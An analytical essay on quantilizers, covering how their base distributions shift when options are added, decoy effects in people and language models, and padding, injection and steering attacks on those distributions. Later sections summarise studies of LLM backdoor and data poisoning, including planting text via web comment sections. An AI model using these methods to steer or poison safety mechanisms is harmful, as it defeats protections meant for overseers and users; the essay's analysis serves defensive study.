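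The size of the effect matters more than the range of q. A new option with base probability v that the quantilizer never picks can now shift up to v/q of the probability among the other options, compared with at most v when weights are fixed. Take options A to D again, with weights 1, 1, 3 and 5 and q = 0.2. A poor copy of A appears, ranks last, and takes half of A's weight, which gives it a base probability of 0.05. The quantilizer's probability of picking A falls from 0.5 to 0.25, B stays at 0.5, and C rises from 0 to 0.25. The copy has shifted 0.25, five times its base probability, where with fixed weights it would have shifted 0.05. The effect can be larger for more selective quantilizers, because the same loss of base probability near the top of the ranking is a larger share of a smaller quota.

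Most real cases probably lie between full substitution and none. Nested logit, a model widely used in economics, covers this range. It sorts options into groups called nests, picks a nest, and then picks an option within it by Luce's formula. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* defines a nest's weight as the sum of its members' weights raised to a power η. If the train and both buses each have weight 1 and η = 1 for the bus nest, the train's share is one third, as under fixed weights. Its share is 0.414 at η = 0.5 and approaches one half as η approaches 0.

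When η is above 1, adding an option to a nest can raise the probability of the options already in it. Suppose the train has weight 9, each bus has weight 1, and the bus nest has η = 2. Without the blue bus, the red bus has probability 0.1. Adding the blue bus raises the nest's weight to 2² = 4, so the buses together get 4/13 and the red bus gets 0.154, which violates regularity. Economists sometimes estimate values of η above 1, for instance in a study of product bundling. A base distribution can therefore violate regularity even before a quantilizer is applied.

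### Asking people about each new menu

Some designers will show people the current menu, record what they choose, and use the frequencies as the base distribution instead of storing weights. This keeps the base distribution up to date, but also makes it depend on the menu in every way that people's choices do.

The attraction effect is the best-known example. Kruis and colleagues describe an experiment by the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson and the psychologist Amos Tversky in which 36% of one group chose a nice pen over $6 in cash. A second group could also choose a less attractive pen. Only 2% of them chose it, but 46% chose the nice pen.

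If these frequencies are the base distribution of a 0.5-quantilizer that ranks the nice pen first, the cash second and the worse pen last, adding the worse pen raises the nice pen's probability from 0.72 to 0.92. With fixed weights, adding an option that takes 2% would have lowered it slightly, to 0.706. The quantilizer doubles the 10-point shift in people's choices to 20 points because it divides the base probability of everything it selects by q, which is 0.5 here. If the quantilizer ranks the cash first, the shift has no effect, because the cash has more than half of the base probability in both groups and the quantilizer always picks it.

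A new option can raise an existing option's share even when some people choose the new one. Berbeglia (2018), in *The Generalized Stochastic Preference Choice Model*, reports another of Simonson and Tversky's experiments, in which people split evenly between cameras costing $170 and $240. When a $470 camera was added, 21% chose it, the $240 camera's share rose to 57%, and the $170 camera's share fell to 22%. Researchers call this the compromise effect because the camera that gained had become the middle option.

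Group percentages don't show how many individuals behave like this, but a 2025 experiment by Filiz-Ozbay, Ozbay and Vu gives a more direct count. According to Hashidate and Yoshihara's *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* (2026), 104 people divided $10 between themselves and someone else by assigning probabilities to the available splits. Each person faced a menu of three splits (keep everything, share equally, give everything away) and each of the three possible pairs. Of the 104, 42% violated regularity, and only 17% settled on a definite choice in all four menus. Choices about giving may be unusual, because the most generous option sets a standard that people feel they are falling short of. Hashidate and Yoshihara's theory builds on that idea and predicts violations only when the new option is more generous than all the old ones.

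The attraction effect does not always appear, however. Valkanova and Yordanov cite two sets of failed replications from 2014, along with a reply in which Joel Huber and others, whose 1982 work introduced the effect, argued that it returns reliably when experimenters keep the main features of the original design. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company, reports testing a well-known magazine example on 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. Everyone could choose a cheap online subscription or a combined print and online one for $125. Half also saw a print-only subscription for $125, which is plainly worse than the combined one. Among participants without AI help, this decoy did not increase the share who chose the combined subscription.

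So a designer can't assume that the effect will or won't appear. Laboratory experiments that produce it tend to place the decoy carefully next to its target, and a menu that grows for ordinary reasons may seldom contain such a pair. Berbeglia cites some evidence from outside the laboratory, an analysis of real purchases of packaged goods. For some product categories, no random utility model could fit the data well. Every random utility model satisfies regularity, so violations of regularity could explain the poor fit, although such a model can fail for other reasons.

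If adding an option never makes any single person more likely to choose x, a condition called regularity, it can't make x more likely on average. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives an example where adding z raises the average probability of x from 0.45 to 0.55, and attributes this to combining two people with different tastes. But the probability of x rises for each person, from 0.2 to 0.3 and from 0.7 to 0.8, so both already violated regularity. They satisfied only a weaker condition, under which each option has a fixed score and its probability increases with its own score and decreases with its rivals' scores. Pooling did reverse which option was more popular, because y is ahead of x when only those two are available, while x gets a majority of the choices from all three.

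### Asking a language model

A designer may want a base distribution over actions whose frequencies nobody has counted, such as plans written in plain English. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online post that develops ideas from Taylor's paper, suggests training a generative model on what people write, then prompting it with a description of a good person who wants to accomplish the task and is about to explain how. The quantilizer draws several samples and returns the best. The post gives this method only lukewarm support, because filtering harder for good outputs also makes it more likely that the model has produced something no good person would do.

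How such a base distribution reacts to a new option depends largely on the prompt. If the prompt describes only the task, and the program discards any sampled action that isn't available, the remaining actions keep their relative probabilities, as with fixed weights. An option the model has never encountered then gets almost no weight, and the result is close to a distribution fixed in advance. If the prompt lists the menu, changing the list can change the model's probabilities for every option.

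In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) report a preregistered experiment of almost 300,000 calls to Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. One task was to identify the topic of a bank customer's message. They started with the correct label and the strongest wrong one, added a third label, and measured how much the odds between the original two changed. They focused on texts where both original labels had a real chance, and they subtracted the variation between identical calls.

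Every kind of added label changed the odds between the existing options. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which got at most 0.1% of the probability, typically shifted them by a factor of about 1.2, enough to turn a 50/50 split into 55/45. If the existing options had kept fixed weights, adding an option that small could have moved at most 0.1% of the probability. The effect grew with the length of the list, typically reaching a factor of about 2.7 with 255 options.

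They also ran a version of the red bus test by adding a paraphrase of the wrong label. The average probability Jev gave the correct label fell from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas Luce's formula predicts about 0.49. The paraphrase took its probability almost entirely from the wrong label. This result is close to the blue bus pattern, although the paraphrase got only about a third of the two labels' combined probability instead of half.

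The researchers also ran two smaller models for comparison, and the effect of an added label depended heavily on their design. One scored each option separately and then normalized the scores, and adding a label barely changed its odds. The other read the probability of each label from a prompt that listed them all, and adding a single label typically changed its odds by a factor of two to three. Asking Jev a separate yes/no question about each option also made its scores stable, but it then picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. The results cover one product and one kind of task, and they come from a preprint by employees of a small company. Still, this is the most careful of the tests on language models, because it was preregistered and allowed for noise.

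A change in odds violates the ratio condition but not necessarily regularity. The clearest evidence of regularity violations is older. Valkanova and Yordanov asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a recruiter choosing between two candidates with mirrored strengths. For example, one had three years of one skill and six of another, and the other had six and three. They then added a decoy who was worse than one candidate, the target, on both skills but worse than the other on only one. They averaged over every order of the candidates because both models strongly favored certain positions. The decoy raised the probability of choosing the target in all six occupations for GPT-3.5 and in five of six for GPT-4. The exception was mechanical engineering, where a decoy with the same degree as the target did produce the effect. A warning about decoys in the prompt did not remove the effect. Decoys that were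 worse than both candidates had little influence.

That last result is the opposite of what a quantilizer does with fixed weights, where adding an option worse than all the others widens the selection. A quantilizer whose base distribution comes from such a model would be sensitive in both ways.

Newer studies find that the problem has persisted, though most don't test regularity. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) found attraction and compromise effects in several GPT models, both when the models chose and when they only offered suggestions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) asked 12 models to choose between two investments, then added a third with a lower return and higher risk than either. It scored each model from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the odds between the original two did not change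 and 0.5 means that they changed by a factor of three. Scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920, and of the six rationality tests, the models did worst on independence overall. The models answered with a single token, without reasoning first, so the scores may not carry over to models that deliberate. Their rankings of the investments stayed fairly stable, but the strength of their preferences changed. This would matter little to someone who takes the model's top answer, but it matters for a quantilizer, which ranks options with its own utility function and uses the model only for the probabilities.

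Larger models or longer reasoning may not solve this. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models a choice between a standard and a premium product and changed only the surrounding story, such as whether the purchase was a treat or a routine replacement. On average the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the story suggested pleasure. Neither size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect. These trials had no decoy, so they show that a base distribution can change even when the menu doesn't.

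An option's position in the list also affects how often it is chosen, and adding an option can change the positions of the others. In a test of shopping agents choosing among three products, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that being first on the list cut a product's chance of being chosen by 21 to 37 percentage points in five of six models. Inserting a new product above the first one could therefore make the original first product more likely to be chosen, just by moving it to second place.

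People who consult a model can pick up its dependence on the menu. In BIT's magazine experiment, advice from Gemini 2.5 Flash made the decoy effect larger. Without the decoy, the model sometimes described the expensive subscription as a pricing trick and steered people to the cheap one. With the decoy, it could correctly explain that the decoy was there to push people towards the combined subscription, then recommend that subscription as the logical choice. Only 70% of the people shown advice finished the experiment, against 94% of those without it, so dropout may explain part of the difference. Even so, a designer who collects human choices in 2026 may be including some choices that people made after asking a chatbot.

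The quantilizer's expected cost is still at most 1/q times that of the base distribution for the current menu, but that distribution can change when an option is added. If adding a decoy doubles the base probability of a harmful action from 0.01 to 0.02, the maximum probability that a 0.1-quantilizer takes that action doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. If a designer judged the base distribution safe before the decoy was added, that judgment may not hold for the new distribution.

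### Telling the cases apart

The base distribution's reaction can be measured without the quantilizer by recording the base probability of every option on a menu, adding one option, and recording the probabilities again. Comparing the two sets of probabilities tests whether the base distribution satisfies the ratio condition and regularity. In the table, v is the new option's base probability, and g is the sum of any increases in the old options' base probabilities.

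| Old options' base probabilities | Case | Most that a never-picked addition can move |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, and v is zero | Fixed in advance | 0 |
| All shrink by the same factor | Fixed weights | v |
| Shrink by different factors, none grows | Draws on similar options | v/q |
| At least one grows | Breaks regularity | (v + g)/q |

The limits in the last two rows are upper bounds, and no limit can exceed 1. A base distribution that comes from people or a model that sees the menu can fall in any of the bottom three rows, depending on the added option.

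The choice of test option matters because nested logit looks exactly like fixed weights if the new option resembles none of the old ones. Options outside the new option's nest keep their ratios to each other. Adding a bicycle, for example, would not reveal that the red and blue buses substitute for each other. The test needs an option that resembles one old option and not another. Ideally, it would include a near copy of an old option, a clearly worse version of it and something unrelated. The mechanical engineering result suggests trying more than one decoy before concluding that there is no attraction effect. If a model supplies the probabilities, the options should appear in every order, or in many random orders, and each menu should be run at least twice, so that position effects and noise aren't mistaken for a reaction to the new option.

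## Measuring what someone who shapes the base distribution can gain

A seller or saboteur might add options to a menu to influence the agent, just as a designer might add them harmlessly to test how the base distribution reacts. How much they can gain depends on how much of the base distribution their options make up and where the utility function ranks those options. Suppose they add weight v to a menu whose total weight was W. Their share of the new distribution is e = v/(W + v). Unless stated otherwise, the old options keep fixed weights, so each old base probability is multiplied by 1 − e.

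### Padding

Padding means adding weight on low-ranked options that the quantilizer never picks. Like adding option E earlier, it affects the old options in the same way as raising q. If the filler makes up a share e of the new base distribution, the effective q for the old options is q/(1 − e). The table shows the effect at q = 0.1.

| Filler's share e | Equivalent q on the original options | Cap on an original option, as a multiple of its original base probability | Probability of picking filler |
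|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.102 | 9.8 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.133 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Small amounts of filler have very little effect. To double the equivalent q, filler must make up half of the whole distribution, and to turn the 0.1-quantilizer into a plain imitator of the original distribution, it must make up nine tenths. When filler's share e exceeds 1 − q, the original options make up less than q of the distribution, and the quantilizer picks filler with probability 1 − (1 − e)/q.

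Padding makes the agent less useful but also safer, as long as the agent never picks the filler. The third column falls because each original option's probability is now capped at (1 − e)/q times its original base probability. Suppose half of the dinner assistant's records are junk orders for a dish that nobody would enjoy. The 0.25-quantilizer then acts like a 0.5-quantilizer on the real dishes. It orders pasta 40% of the time, which it never did before, but it orders the tasting menu with probability 0.04 instead of 0.08, so the expected harm from the allergen falls from 8 to 4.

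A saboteur who wants the agent to pick the filler needs a share of the base distribution above 1 − q. That is more than 90% at q = 0.1 and more than 50% at q = 0.5, so a more selective quantilizer is harder to sabotage this way.

Deleting low-ranked weight has the opposite effect. If someone removes a share d of the original distribution from the bottom, the cap on each remaining option's probability rises by a factor of 1/(1 − d). For example, a curator might throw out the lowest-ranked 30% of the demonstrations, believing this makes the agent safer. This turns a 0.1-quantilizer into a 0.07-quantilizer of the original distribution and raises the limit on its expected cost from 10 to about 14 times the original distribution's, unless the deleted demonstrations were also the costly ones.

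### Injection

Injection means adding options to the base distribution that the utility function ranks above all others. A quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution, so if the added options make up a share e of that distribution, they get min(1, e/q) of the choices. At q = 0.1, a 2% share gets 20% of the choices and a 10% share gets all of them. The original options divide the rest as they would under a more selective quantilizer.

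The factor of 1/q depends on the injected option's rank. If the options above it have a combined base probability of h in the new distribution, with h below q, the quantilizer chooses it with probability min(e, q − h)/q. Suppose it is inserted just below a group that used to fill the quota exactly. The group's base probability shrinks from q to q(1 − e), which leaves a gap of qe, so the quantilizer chooses the new option with probability e. With q = 0.1, an option given 2% of the base distribution is therefore chosen 20% of the time at the top of the ranking and 2% of the time just below that group.

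So an injector needs to know what the utility function rewards, which is often easy to guess. The designer chose a quantilizer because the utility function probably overrates some actions. The designer counted on those actions being rare in the base distribution, but an injector makes them common.

Taylor's bound still holds, but relative to the shaped distribution. Let C be the expected harm of an action from the original distribution and c the harm of the injected one. The shaped distribution has expected harm (1 − e)C + ec, and the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that. In the dinner example, suppose a restaurant owner places fake orders for the tasting menu until they make up 5% of all orders. The tasting menu's base probability rises from 0.02 to 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.069, and the 0.25-quantilizer orders it with probability 0.069/0.25 = 0.276. Its expected harm is 27.6,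 four times the 6.9 expected under the shaped distribution. Real diners' expected harm is still 2, so a designer relying on the original records would have expected at most 8.

### Steering towards a particular option

Someone may want the agent to pick an option that is already on the menu and doesn't rank first. Padding can bring this about. If the target has weight w and the options above it have combined weight H, filler can raise its probability to the peak calculated earlier, w/(w + H), and no higher. The filler needed to reach the peak is

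v = (H + w)/q − W.

In the running example, lifting C from 0 to its peak of 0.6 takes 5/0.2 − 10 = 15 units of filler, which is 60% of the new distribution. The quantilizer's expected utility falls from 3.5 to 2.6. Lifting D to its peak takes 40 units, or 80% of the new distribution. For B the formula gives zero, so B is already at its peak. For A it gives −5, which means that only deleting weight from the bottom can help A.

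Filler is less effective than adding weight to the target itself. At first the two have the same effect, because extra weight enlarges the quota whether it belongs to C or to something worse, and C gets the increase. But 40 more units of its own would raise C's probability of being chosen to 0.8, while filler can raise it to at most 0.6. The advantage of filler is that it is hard to trace. Adding 15 units of filler raises C's probability of being chosen from 0 to 0.6 but lowers its base probability from 0.3 to 0.12, so an auditor looking for actions with inflated base probabilities would pass over C.

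Padding only lowers the caps, so steering by padding also can't break the original guarantee as long as the filler stays unpicked. A designer who relied on the caps loses only performance, but one who had noticed that C was never chosen, and treated that as a safety property, can no longer rely on C being avoided.

Filler has a much larger effect when it takes its base probability only from the top options, as the poor copy of A did earlier. At q = 0.1, such filler with a 2% share of the base distribution can shift 20% of the choices, as much as a top-ranked injection does.

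A manipulator can push a target out of the selection by inserting better options. The target has no chance of being selected once the weight above it fills the quota, which requires an added weight of (qW − H)/(1 − q). In the running example, pushing out B requires an added weight of 1.25. The required weight never exceeds a share q of the new distribution, so at q = 0.1, options making up 10% of the new distribution are enough to push out every original option.

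Unlike filler, the inserted options get chosen. If 1.25 units of an option with utility 5 displace B, the quantilizer picks the new option with probability 0.556 and A with probability 0.444, and its expected utility rises from 3.5 to 4.56. This is an improvement by the agent's utility function, and a restaurant that drives out a rival's dish by offering a better one has done nothing wrong. Whether the insertion counts as manipulation depends on whether the utility function rates the new option correctly, which the designer doesn't know.

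### Comparison with a maximizer

Padding does not affect a maximizer over the support of the base distribution, but if someone injects a single top-scoring option, the maximizer always picks it, however small its share. At the other extreme, an imitator picks the added options in proportion to their share.

The method in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, which returns the best of several samples, only approximates the exact rule. Drawing ten samples corresponds roughly to q = 0.1, and under both rules no action can be more than ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution. But the best of ten samples is an injected option with probability 1 − (1 − e)^10, and it is filler with probability e^10, since all ten samples must be filler. The table gives the probability that each rule picks the added options.

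| Added share | Maximizer | Exact 0.1-quantilizer | Best of ten samples | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% filler | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 90% filler | 0 | 0 | 0.349 | 0.9 |
| 2% top-ranked | 1 | 0.2 | 0.183 | 0.02 |
| 10% top-ranked | 1 | 1 | 0.651 | 0.1 |

Sampling removes the exact rule's sharp thresholds. An injector who supplies 10% of the base distribution no longer determines every choice, but a saboteur who makes 90% of it filler now gets some of that filler chosen.

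Against an attacker with a small share of the base distribution, the quantilizer's worst case is far better than the maximizer's. With fixed weights, an attacker with a 2% share can control the maximizer completely, but can control only a fifth of the 0.1-quantilizer's choices by injection and at most a fiftieth by padding. However, only the quantilizer is vulnerable to padding. It also loses its advantage against injection once the attacker's share reaches q, so a very selective quantilizer offers little protection. According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper, quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Heavy injection and heavy padding push a base distribution towards those two cases.

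### Why steering is not a money pump

A money pump is a series of trades in which an agent pays a little at each step and ends up holding what it started with. The agent is usually one that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so it pays for every swap. A quantilizer ranks its options by a single utility function, which can't contain such a cycle. When someone adds filler to the menu to steer the quantilizer to C, it loses 0.9 of expected utility on that one decision. If the filler is gone before the next decision, the quantilizer goes back to choosing A half the time and B half the time.

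A trader could still pump a quantilizer for money, but only if the base distribution makes bad trades likely enough. Suppose the agent owns a red mug, and the trader offers to swap it for an otherwise identical blue one for a one-dollar fee. The utility function ranks keeping the red mug above paying to swap. If r is the base probability of keeping it, the quantilizer swaps with probability 1 − r/q when r is below q, and otherwise never swaps. At q = 0.1, ordinary people would have to accept this trade more than 90% of the time for the quantilizer to accept it at all. If they accepted 95% of the time, the quantilizer would accept half the time.

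This applies to any cycle of trades, provided the quantilizer ranks options by the goods and money each would leave it with. It finishes the cycle with the same goods and less money, so at least one trade lowered its utility. With two options on each menu, the quantilizer can complete the cycle only if ordinary people accept each utility-lowering trade more than 1 − q of the time. When q < 1 and people sometimes but not always accept such a trade, the quantilizer accepts it less often than they do.

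A trader who writes the menu can get around this by adding a bad offer. Suppose keeping and swapping have equal weight and q = 0.5. If the menu has only these two options, the quantilizer always keeps its mug. The trader then adds a third offer that is worse than both and has twice the weight of either. The total weight is now 4, so the quota of 2 covers both keeping and swapping, and the quantilizer swaps half the time. After two swaps it has its red mug back and is two dollars poorer, and the trader can make the same offers again. The trader loses nothing on the third offer because the quantilizer never takes it.

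So the exact condition is that keeping and anything better together have a base probability below q on the menu the trader offers. With fixed weights, a trader can arrange this whenever they can add filler offers with enough weight. With a base distribution fixed in advance, they can't, because a new filler offer gets no weight. If the utility function leaves out the fee, keeping and swapping are tied. Under the proportional rule for ties, the quantilizer then swaps as often as ordinary people do. If ties are instead broken by the designer's fixed order and swapping comes first, it swaps up to 1/q times as often as they do.

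A quantilizer caught in a money pump differs from the usual victim, which prefers each trade when it makes it. The quantilizer's utility function ranks every one of those swaps below keeping the mug, but it makes them because its random draw sometimes lands on the second-best option.

### Who can shape the base distribution

The people who provide demonstrations can change the base distribution most directly. In Carey's hopping task, the base distribution came from 3,835 recorded attempts, of which he made 1,462 and a student volunteer made 2,273, over about four hours in total. A 0.01-quantilizer works from the 38 or so attempts with the most forward lean. Adding 39 attempts that lean further than any of these and then fall over would fill the whole top hundredth, and at the average pace, recording them would take less than three minutes. The pinball task used 380 recordings from an existing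 dataset, so four extra recordings would be enough. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with this data, and the trained agents only approximated the quantilizer rule. But when there are few demonstrations, very few people are needed to control a selective quantilizer.

Whoever writes the menu has similar power if the base distribution is uniform over the listed options. With 20 options and q = 0.1, adding twenty worthless options makes the quantilizer choose among the best four instead of the best two, while adding two options that rank at the top gets one of them chosen 91% of the time. If people or a language model see the menu before supplying the probabilities, its author can also influence those probabilities through decoys and the order of the list.

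The agent's own earlier actions can shape the base distribution without anyone intending it. Suppose the designer recomputes the dinner assistant's base distribution every month from the restaurant's orders, and the assistant places a fifth of them. In the first month the tasting menu has base probability 0.02, and the assistant orders it with probability 0.08. If ordinary diners don't change their habits, the tasting menu's share of the next month's records is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.032, so the assistant's probability rises to 0.128. Both probabilities keep rising until the base probability settles at 0.08 and the assistant's at 0.32, which raises the expected harm from 8 to 32.

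If the assistant places a share s of the orders, the base probability of the top-ranked dish settles at (1 − s)γ/(1 − s/q), where γ is the dish's share among ordinary diners. If either s or this probability reaches q, the assistant ends up ordering the top dish every time. At s = 0.23, the assistant's probability of ordering the tasting menu settles at 0.77. At s = 0.24, it climbs to 1, and the quantilizer has become a maximizer. The cost guarantee still holds each month relative to that month's records, so a monthly check would find nothing wrong.

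A comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes using this drift on purpose. It suggests asking a generative model for the research of a pretty good biologist, rather than the best biologist in the world on their best day, then feeding the outputs back in as training data and letting the standard for "pretty good" rise over time. The post's author did not find this very comforting, because a continuous path could also lead from an average human to a dangerous model. Another comment argues that the trade-off between safety and filtering matters less than the vulnerabilities of a training distribution that was never safe.

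### How little training data can shift a model

The formulas use a manipulator's share of the base distribution. If the designer builds that distribution by counting frequencies in the data, this share equals the manipulator's share of the data. If the designer trains a model on the data and samples from it, the two shares can be very different.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed in documents meant to teach a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase, in this case producing gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those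 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In smaller experiments on a different backdoor, and on fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. In one of these, more training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

If a quantilizer draws on such a model, a tiny share of the training data can determine nearly the whole base distribution when the trigger is present and almost none of it otherwise. Measuring the base distribution on ordinary prompts would show nothing unusual. The utility function would rank gibberish at the bottom, but the quantilizer's selection doesn't help much when gibberish makes up almost the entire distribution, because few good options are left.

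A shift in the model's preferences that needs no trigger is closer to injection. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text in which 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens came from material favoring one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. They then measured how often the models gave a higher likelihood to new statements favoring the promoted company than to the same statements with the names swapped. The preference shifted clearly towards the promoted company, by about the same amount in small and large models, particularly at the higher doses.

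Fine-tuning the models on clean instruction-following examples removed more of the shift from the larger ones. The smallest kept about 40% of it and the largest less than 15%. That is encouraging, though the largest model tested is tiny by current standards. A quantilizer could also magnify the remaining shift. If that shift added two percentage points to the probability of recommending the promoted company, and the utility function ranked that recommendation first, a 0.1-quantilizer would recommend it up to 20 points more often. We can't tell from the study how many points to expect, because it measured which statement was more likely but not by how much.

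Graf and colleagues also estimated whether an outsider could get such text into training data through public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of the 181,857 web pages they scanned. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those got past the filters used to build a public training dataset. Multiplying the three gives a 0.13% chance that text aimed at a given page ends up in the data. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in that dataset. Advertisements would not work, since their content doesn't appear in the extracted text. Some developers have a model rewrite their training data to improve it, which removes gibberish attacks but keeps about two thirds of the planted claims.

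Adding clean data doesn't reliably dilute the effect of poisoned data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned small models on examples meant to make them answer the prompt "Michael" in German without affecting other prompts. With the total number of examples fixed, the rate of German answers first rose and then fell as the poisoned share grew. Qwen3-8B answered in German at most 4% of the time after training on 100,000 poisoned examples alone, while Gemma-3-4b-it reached 92%, in a single run, with 2,500 poisoned examples and 97,500 clean ones. When there were few poisoned examples, too much clean data weakened the effect again. C's probability also rises and then falls as filler is added, but that curve follows from the arithmetic of the quota. The fine-tuning curve depends on how models learn, and nobody can calculate its peak in advance from the shares.

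The training counterpart of padding is untargeted junk. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) replaced a fraction ε of the training tokens with junk and measured the relative increase in perplexity, or how badly the model predicts clean text. The increase was roughly proportional to ε^a. They prove that under smooth conditions the exponent a should generally be 2, so a tenth of the junk would do a hundredth of the damage, and small amounts would be nearly harmless. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare, extreme examples that account for much of what the model learns. In a simplified, exactly solvable regression model, the exponent can be as low as one half when the data are limited relative to the size of the problem, so a hundredth of the junk still does a tenth of the damage.

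These experiments measured the model's overall quality, not its probabilities over a menu of actions, so they don't give a value for e in q/(1 − e). Junk that appears in its own kind of document may hardly affect the model's answers to a well-formed question. Sensitivity to the junk also changed during training, and larger models were more sensitive at a comparable stage, so a designer can't assume that a single measurement on a small model holds for a larger one.

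## Judging whether the inconsistency is a failure of rationality

Even if nobody tampers with the base distribution, a 0.2-quantilizer never picks C from a menu of A to D, but picks it half the time once E is added, although it never picks E. Many economists would call this a mistake in reasoning, regardless of its consequences. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives the example of someone who chooses apple pie over brownies, then switches to brownies on hearing that crème caramel is also available.

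The statistician Herman Chernoff, the economist Peter Hammond and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson have each given a well-known argument that such choices are wrong and not merely odd. Much of this work assumes a chooser with a preference between any two options, so it isn't obvious that the arguments apply to a rule that picks at random.

### Chernoff's objection to minimax regret

In 1954 Chernoff criticized minimax regret, a rule for people who can't assign probabilities to the possible states of the world. An option's regret in a state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose a stallholder has to decide what to sell tomorrow, when the weather may be hot or cold.

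| Stock | Payoff if hot | Payoff if cold | Largest regret without soup | Largest regret with soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 10 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Sandwiches | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Soup | 0 | 12 | – | 10 |

Adding soup to the menu switches the rule's choice from ice cream to sandwiches, because soup raises the best payoff in cold weather from 5 to 12. Chernoff thought that an option nobody wants should not affect the choice among the rest. Economists have since named contraction consistency after him, and *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions* (Kretz and Puppe, 2025) lists it under both his name and Sen's α.

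This objection applies unchanged to a random rule, because it concerns only which options the rule may choose from each menu. It is also a stronger objection to a quantilizer than to minimax regret. An option that has a lower payoff than some other option in every state never sets the best payoff in any state, so adding it doesn't affect the other options' regret and can't change the minimax regret choice. Adding E can change a quantilizer's choice even if E is worse than A, B, C and D in every state.

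However, Chernoff's objection appeals to what seems reasonable, which gives someone who disagrees no reason to accept it. Chernoff himself found that no criterion met every requirement he thought an objective one should meet. In *Rational choice*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that people who get what they want despite violating such intuitions have no reason to care about them. He thinks anyone who calls a person irrational should show them that their choices frustrate their own aims, which requires looking at choices made in sequence.

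### Planning through a decision tree

A decision tree sets out a series of choices and the outcomes they lead to. Hammond's consequentialism is the principle that what a person may end up with should depend only on which outcomes the tree contains, not on the order of the choices. For trees without chance events, contraction consistency follows from this principle in three steps.

1. Suppose the chooser may take x from a large menu, and let S be a smaller menu that contains x.
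2. Build a tree in which the chooser either takes one of the options outside S or moves on to S. It has the same outcomes as the large menu, so the chooser must be able to end up with x.
3. The only way to x is through S, so the chooser must be willing to take x from S.

The argument needs only a list of the options a chooser may take at each point, not preferences between pairs of options. Ahmed defines the options a chooser may take as those it has some chance of taking. A quantilizer has such a list, so Hammond's test can be applied to it.

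Suppose the agent first chooses between taking E and going on to a menu of A to D. Going on has half of the base probability and better expected results, so the 0.2-quantilizer always goes on. It then takes A or B, each half the time. If it had faced all five options at once, it would have taken C half the time. Splitting the choice into two steps also breaks the cost guarantee. A has a base probability of 0.05 among the five options, so choosing it half the time makes it ten times as likely as under the base distribution, but a 0.2-quantilizer should make it at most five times as likely.

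Ahmed thinks Hammond's principle is too strong. In his example, a hiring committee has three suitable candidates and would be happy to pick one at random. The HR department requires the committee to eliminate one first, so the committee drops whoever comes last in the alphabet and picks at random from the other two. This violates Hammond's principle, because the third candidate can no longer get the job. But the committee wanted a suitable person and was certain to get one, so it has nothing to regret.

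Under Ahmed's weaker test, a series of choices must never lead to an outcome the chooser would have rejected from the full set at the start. He shows that a chooser can pass this test while violating contraction consistency. For example, someone might accept either fruit or ice cream from a dessert menu that also has cheese, but refuse ice cream when the cheese is gone. Ahmed considers this odd but not irrational.

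A quantilizer fails even this weaker test. Suppose one restaurant serves A, C and D, and another serves B, C and D. With the same weights as before, the total at each restaurant is 9 and the quota is 1.8. The best dish at each fills 1 of that and C fills the other 0.8, so the quantilizer picks C with probability 0.444. If it faced all four dishes together, it would choose between A and B and never pick C. Foresight doesn't help, since the chance of C is the same at both restaurants.

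The quantilizer also does worse here by its own two standards, expected utility and the guarantee that caps each dish's probability. If ordinary people visit the first restaurant at least a fifth of the time, the quantilizer always goes there, because that gives the higher expected utility. Its expected utility is then 3.11, compared with 3.5 if it chooses directly among the four dishes. It also takes A with probability 0.556, which exceeds A's cap of 0.5 on the full menu.

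This example violates expansion consistency, or γ. Under γ, if a chooser may take the same option from each of two menus, they may also take it from the two menus combined. Ahmed counts γ as a requirement of rationality, although he rejects α.

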